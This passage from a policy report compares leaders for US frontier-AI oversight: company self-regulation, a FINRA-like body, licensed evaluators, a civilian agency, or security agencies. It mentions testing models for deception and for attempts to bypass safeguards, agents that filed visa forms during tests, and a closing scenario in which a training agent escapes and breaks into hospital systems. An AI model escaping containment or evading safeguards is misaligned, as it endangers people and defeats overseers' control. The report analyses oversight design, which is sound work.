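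Foreign competition was also a smaller problem in these cases than it is for AI. A French reactor cannot take customers from one in Pennsylvania, and a foreign dealer that wants to serve American investors generally has to register with the SEC. Chemical companies do compete internationally, but Responsible Care's rules were loose enough to cost them little. Biologists in other countries joined the 1974 pause, and Britain soon wrote its own guidelines, whereas Chinese AI developers have made no similar promise.

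AI also changes faster than any of these industries did. A nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same equipment, so an inspection every two years can catch a slow decline. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years. The NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue its guidelines. In September, Amodei feared that a far more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months. An AI scheme would need evaluators who are always present and rules that an agency can revise in weeks.

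These cases are least informative about pacing. Most of what INPO asked operators to do was profitable, since a plant with fewer emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. FINRA's rules restrict how dealers treat customers but not how fast the dealers grow, and Responsible Care let each company choose its own targets. Only the biologists agreed to hold back their most promising work, and they did so before there was any money in it. The nuclear and securities cases support private inspection and standard-setting backed by a federal agency, but they give little reason to expect that competitors would slow down together for long without a law.

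## Who should lead: companies, an independent body or a federal agency?

Five candidates to lead have serious supporters in Washington: the companies themselves, convened by officials; a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision; government-licensed private evaluators; a civilian agency; and the intelligence and defence establishment. A good leader would know enough to recognise a dangerous model and would act before the next one arrives. It would also be independent of the companies, able to punish them, and accountable to the public for its mistakes. None of the five does well on all these criteria.

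### The companies, with government as convener

The main argument for company leadership is expertise. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, writes that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review. Few AI companies would lend their best engineers to inspect a rival, but the adviser argues that enough other top engineers worry about AI to staff a peer-review body. The adviser adds that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president, so the companies will have to build that body themselves.

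The Trump administration has mostly taken this side. According to Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

An obvious objection is that nobody could make a company join or obey. Supporters can reply that companies would have a reason to cooperate, because one company's disaster would destroy public trust in all of them, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. But if Washington cannot intervene, AI companies do not face the threat of regulation that helped make self-regulation work in other industries. The June directive against Anthropic suggests that officials can act quickly against a single company, but it does not show that they can regulate a whole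 industry.

### A self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body in July 2026 that would resemble FINRA, the securities dealers' regulator. It would work in stages:

1. The body sets capability benchmarks, and any organisation whose model exceeds them becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. These labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release.
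3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. It updates its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually writes its own, which the labs cannot see.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

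The companies would provide most of the money, so the body could afford expert staff and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. In July the administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But the Accord that Trump obtained in September created no such body.

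David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, calls the body Hassabis proposes a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him as saying that the word "self-regulatory" disguises a new government regulator and that the delays would let China win. He is right that the body would become a regulator once models needed its approval. His comparison with aircraft and drugs is weaker, because those can take years to approve, whereas Hassabis would allow 30 days and exempt less capable models.

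But a deadline does not entirely remove the problem. If a developer could release its model on day 31 even if the body had not finished testing, a short-staffed body would approve models by default. If the developer had to wait, the queue that Sacks predicts could form.

Other critics think the plan gives the government too small a role. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts such a body only as one part of a larger system. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and works under a federal agency. AI has no comparable federal laws, so Congress would have to pass some before a similar body could do the same job.

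### Licensed private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on private evaluators. OpenAI supports it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X, describes the original version. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed evaluator. The Commerce Department would license these evaluators through a new under secretary for AI security.

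These evaluators would do more than the Accord's auditors, who check only that a company's controls work as intended. They would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. But a company that spent $9 billion over the three years would be exempt, however dangerous its models were.

If companies pay the evaluators who judge them, that payment is the arrangement's main weakness. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the NSA, and two colleagues compare such arrangements to credit ratings. Companies that issued securities paid for those ratings, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing evaluators would help, because they would fear losing their licence as well as losing a client. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep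 all industry money out of the process that defines a "safe" model, though companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

Licensing officials would also have to decide which personal and financial ties disqualify an evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article gives no example of METR softening a finding. It says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, but Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least that much. Still, a public rule on such ties would be better than letting each company decide whether its evaluator is independent.

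A shortage of evaluators would also cause delays. According to the newsletter, if only three firms qualified and each review took nine months to arrange, the wait would amount to a ban. Licensing more evaluators would shorten the wait but make it easier for a company to find a lenient one, unless officials chose which evaluator each company used. The bill would require Congress's audit office to examine the market every year for capacity, independence and barriers to entry. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits alone are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models.

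### A civilian agency

In June, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. His model for oversight is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with wider duties, including promoting competition and protecting personal data. They argue that when officials stretch old laws to cover new technology, the gaps and shortcuts accumulate like debt.

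An agency's main advantage is that it can act openly. Federal agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, consider public comments and defend their decisions in court. In June, by contrast, officials lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after informal negotiations, so other companies learned little about what would satisfy the government next time.

Those procedures also take time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe what scholars call the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can adapt. (Amodei uses "pacing" differently.) Congress could reduce the problem by writing the agency's purposes into law and letting the agency update the tests itself. It could also let the agency pay more than the normal federal salary scale, as it already does for the SEC.

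CAISI could start sooner than a new agency because it already has agreements with five developers and experience testing their models. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, and in 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress could avoid the conflict in AI, and still save some time, by moving CAISI's staff and agreements into a new agency.

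Legal independence would not guarantee independent judgement, however. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that relied on developers to interpret their own test results could make the same mistake.

### The intelligence and defence establishment

Clayton calls AI "a national security issue", and there are good reasons to involve the agencies he oversees. The NSA runs the classified tests of hacking ability, and foreign spies are interested in the companies' secrets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that any body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Intelligence agencies have long experience in guarding secrets of this kind.

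But these agencies also want better AI for their own work. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for restricting military uses of Claude. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the idea of an arms race makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. An agency whose main duty is to keep America ahead would find it hard to slow down an American company.

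Clayton answers that the government promoted aviation and safety at the same time. This is a poor example, because Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash. He also says the SEC helped companies raise money while protecting investors. That comparison is better, because honest disclosure can make investors more willing to buy shares. But slowing a model for safety is harder to combine with being first to develop it.

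His leadership may be less military than his title suggests. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, he said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trahan objects that the Force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

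### The candidates compared

| | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence from the companies | Power to sanction | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, with officials convening | Very high | Fast when they agree | None | Exclusion from the group | Customers and lawsuits |
| Self-regulatory organisation | High | Weeks, if its supervisor approves rules quickly | Partial, since companies fund it | Refusal of a US release, once Congress allows it | Through the supervising agency |
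| Licensed evaluators | High but scarce | Quick to notice a problem, but others must act | Partial, if companies pay them | None of their own | Published reviews and the risk of losing a licence |
| Civilian agency | Limited at present | Slow rules, but fast emergency orders if Congress allows them | Good at first, with a risk of capture | Fines and halts, if Congress grants them | Congress, courts and published decisions |
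| Intelligence and defence | High on hacking, lower elsewhere | Fast | Mixed, since they are also customers | Contracts and presidential pressure | Mostly secret oversight by Congress |

A self-regulatory organisation and licensed evaluators both need a federal agency to act on what they find. Whichever option Congress chose, it would still have to decide which agency should do this.

The choice between a civilian and a security agency depends partly on the type of danger. Judging whether a model could attack a foreign network requires classified information, while investigating why an agent escaped from a test usually does not. A civilian agency can ask the NSA for a classified assessment and publish its own decision without the sensitive details. An intelligence agency would find it much harder to hold public hearings or explain its reasons. This favours civilian leadership with help from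 the security agencies, unless most of the danger comes from foreign governments.

### Two theories of how oversight fails

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, has too much at stake for him to set the industry's pace. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but says that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which is leading the race, and that the company can revise the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. He also notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

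Karpf applies the argument to embedded evaluators' salaries. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. He rejects the comparison with bank examiners because the examiners have the government's power behind them.

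Some of these problems can be fixed. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they examined, and Congress could apply the same rule to AI evaluators. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage to itself. InfoCom reported that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can propose a good rule that also helps its business, but its interest is a reason to have someone else decide whether it has complied.

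Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for Karpf's view. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had privately shown to lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

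The economist George Stigler raised a different problem in 1971, arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies have much to gain from a rule while each customer has little to lose. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors, which lets existing companies charge 100 million subscribers an extra $1 a month. The companies gain $1.2 billion a year and can afford many lobbyists, while each subscriber loses $12 and probably never reads the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

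Karpf's argument supports moving decisions from the companies to a public authority that can fine them. Stigler's argument is a reason to worry about that authority too, because companies will try harder to influence it the more power it has over who may compete. That supports narrow powers, published decisions, and rules that officials cannot easily use to keep newcomers out.

A law could address both problems by letting an agency halt any frontier model that poses a specified danger, but forbidding the agency to limit the number of developers or consider whether a halt would hurt an established company's profits. Stronger liability would also help, since industries may find it harder to influence many judges and juries than one specialist agency. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for the worst accidents.

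### Smaller companies, open models and civil liberties

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him on the request for an antitrust waiver, but his concern applies to any body that the leading developers fund or advise. A compulsory $20 million review would cost a company that earns $20 billion only 0.1% of its revenue, but would bankrupt many start-ups. Hassabis and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both try to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on the most capable or largest developers.

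Open models are harder to fit into any of these systems because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off after an accident. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence before an open release, but this would also help companies that sell closed models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens the danger to letting drug companies design the approval process for cheap generic copies of their products.

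The industry disagrees about this. In July most major technology companies signed a letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI, but Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that Clayton has warned that people can use open models for good or "nefarious" purposes. If the security agencies led, open-model developers might face classified tests whose results they could neither see nor challenge.

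Civil-liberties groups worry about what the government would do with such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objections to the administration's efforts to override state laws without an act of Congress. If oversight were secret, people could not tell whether officials had restrained a company for safety or punished it for refusing to help with surveillance. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Publishing the reasons for decisions and giving seats to public representatives would help, but a body that took on every social effect of AI might do its safety work less well.

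### Which should come first?

Hassabis would start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later. Clayton also expects rules to develop through dialogue with the companies. A voluntary stage would give everyone time to learn which tests work before Congress requires them. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests are ready, or by when, so that stage could last indefinitely. InfoCom reports Amodei's warning that the public would be in danger if even one company backed away from its voluntary commitments.

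Writing the law first would keep the companies from setting the terms, but it could take a long time. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for safety legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under a Republican president. An early law could also require tests that soon become obsolete. Congress could limit this risk by setting only a minimum and leaving states free to do more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed that change to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November.

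A third possibility is a private scheme that ends when a law replaces it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but supports a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The 2023 commitments were also meant to be temporary, but the regulations that should have replaced them never came. A better version would have a fixed end date and require evaluators to hand their methods and records to the new agency. If Congress had not passed a law by that date, the companies would have to renew the scheme publicly or explain why they would not.

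Such a scheme should not block stronger rules while it lasts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made this point about a federal proposal to override some state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators at work, so Congress can no longer pass a law before any private arrangements begin. It can still decide when those arrangements end and what replaces them.

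### One incident under each candidate

Suppose at 6 p.m. on a Friday in 2027, staff at a frontier developer discover that an AI agent in training has broken into a hospital chain's computers. They disconnect it before anyone is hurt but don't know how it escaped. The company plans to start using the same model for research on Monday morning. The row for licensed evaluators is based on Anthropic's leaked draft, and the row for a civilian agency assumes the agency has the powers Amodei outlined in November.

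| Who leads | Who hears about it | Who could order a halt | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The other companies, and officials if the developer chooses | The developer's executives | The executives and board |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation and its federal supervisor | The organisation, if its powers cover internal use | Its board, then the supervisor |
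| Licensed evaluators | The evaluator, then the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | The department and the judge |
| Civilian agency | The agency | The agency's head | The agency's head, before Congress and the courts |
| Intelligence and defence | The Super Intelligence Force | Nobody directly, though the president could press the company | The president, perhaps without giving reasons |

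State reporting duties would also apply, unless Congress had overridden them. Whoever led, the hospital chain would also need to know, so it could check its systems and protect its patients.

Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. An evaluator who learned of the break-in on Friday at 6 p.m. could wait until Monday at 6 p.m., after the company had restarted the model. The department would then have to persuade a judge that the model met the high standard for a halt, before anyone knew why the agent had escaped. A civilian agency with the powers in Amodei's outline could stop the model over the weekend for inadequate safeguards, without proving that another attack was imminent.

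The agency might be wrong. If engineers found on Tuesday that a simple error in the test environment was the cause, the company would have lost several days of work for little benefit. The company could challenge the order in court, and Congress could question the agency's head. If the executives had instead decided to continue and the agent had attacked a second hospital, the patients could sue, but no public official would have had the authority to prevent the attack.
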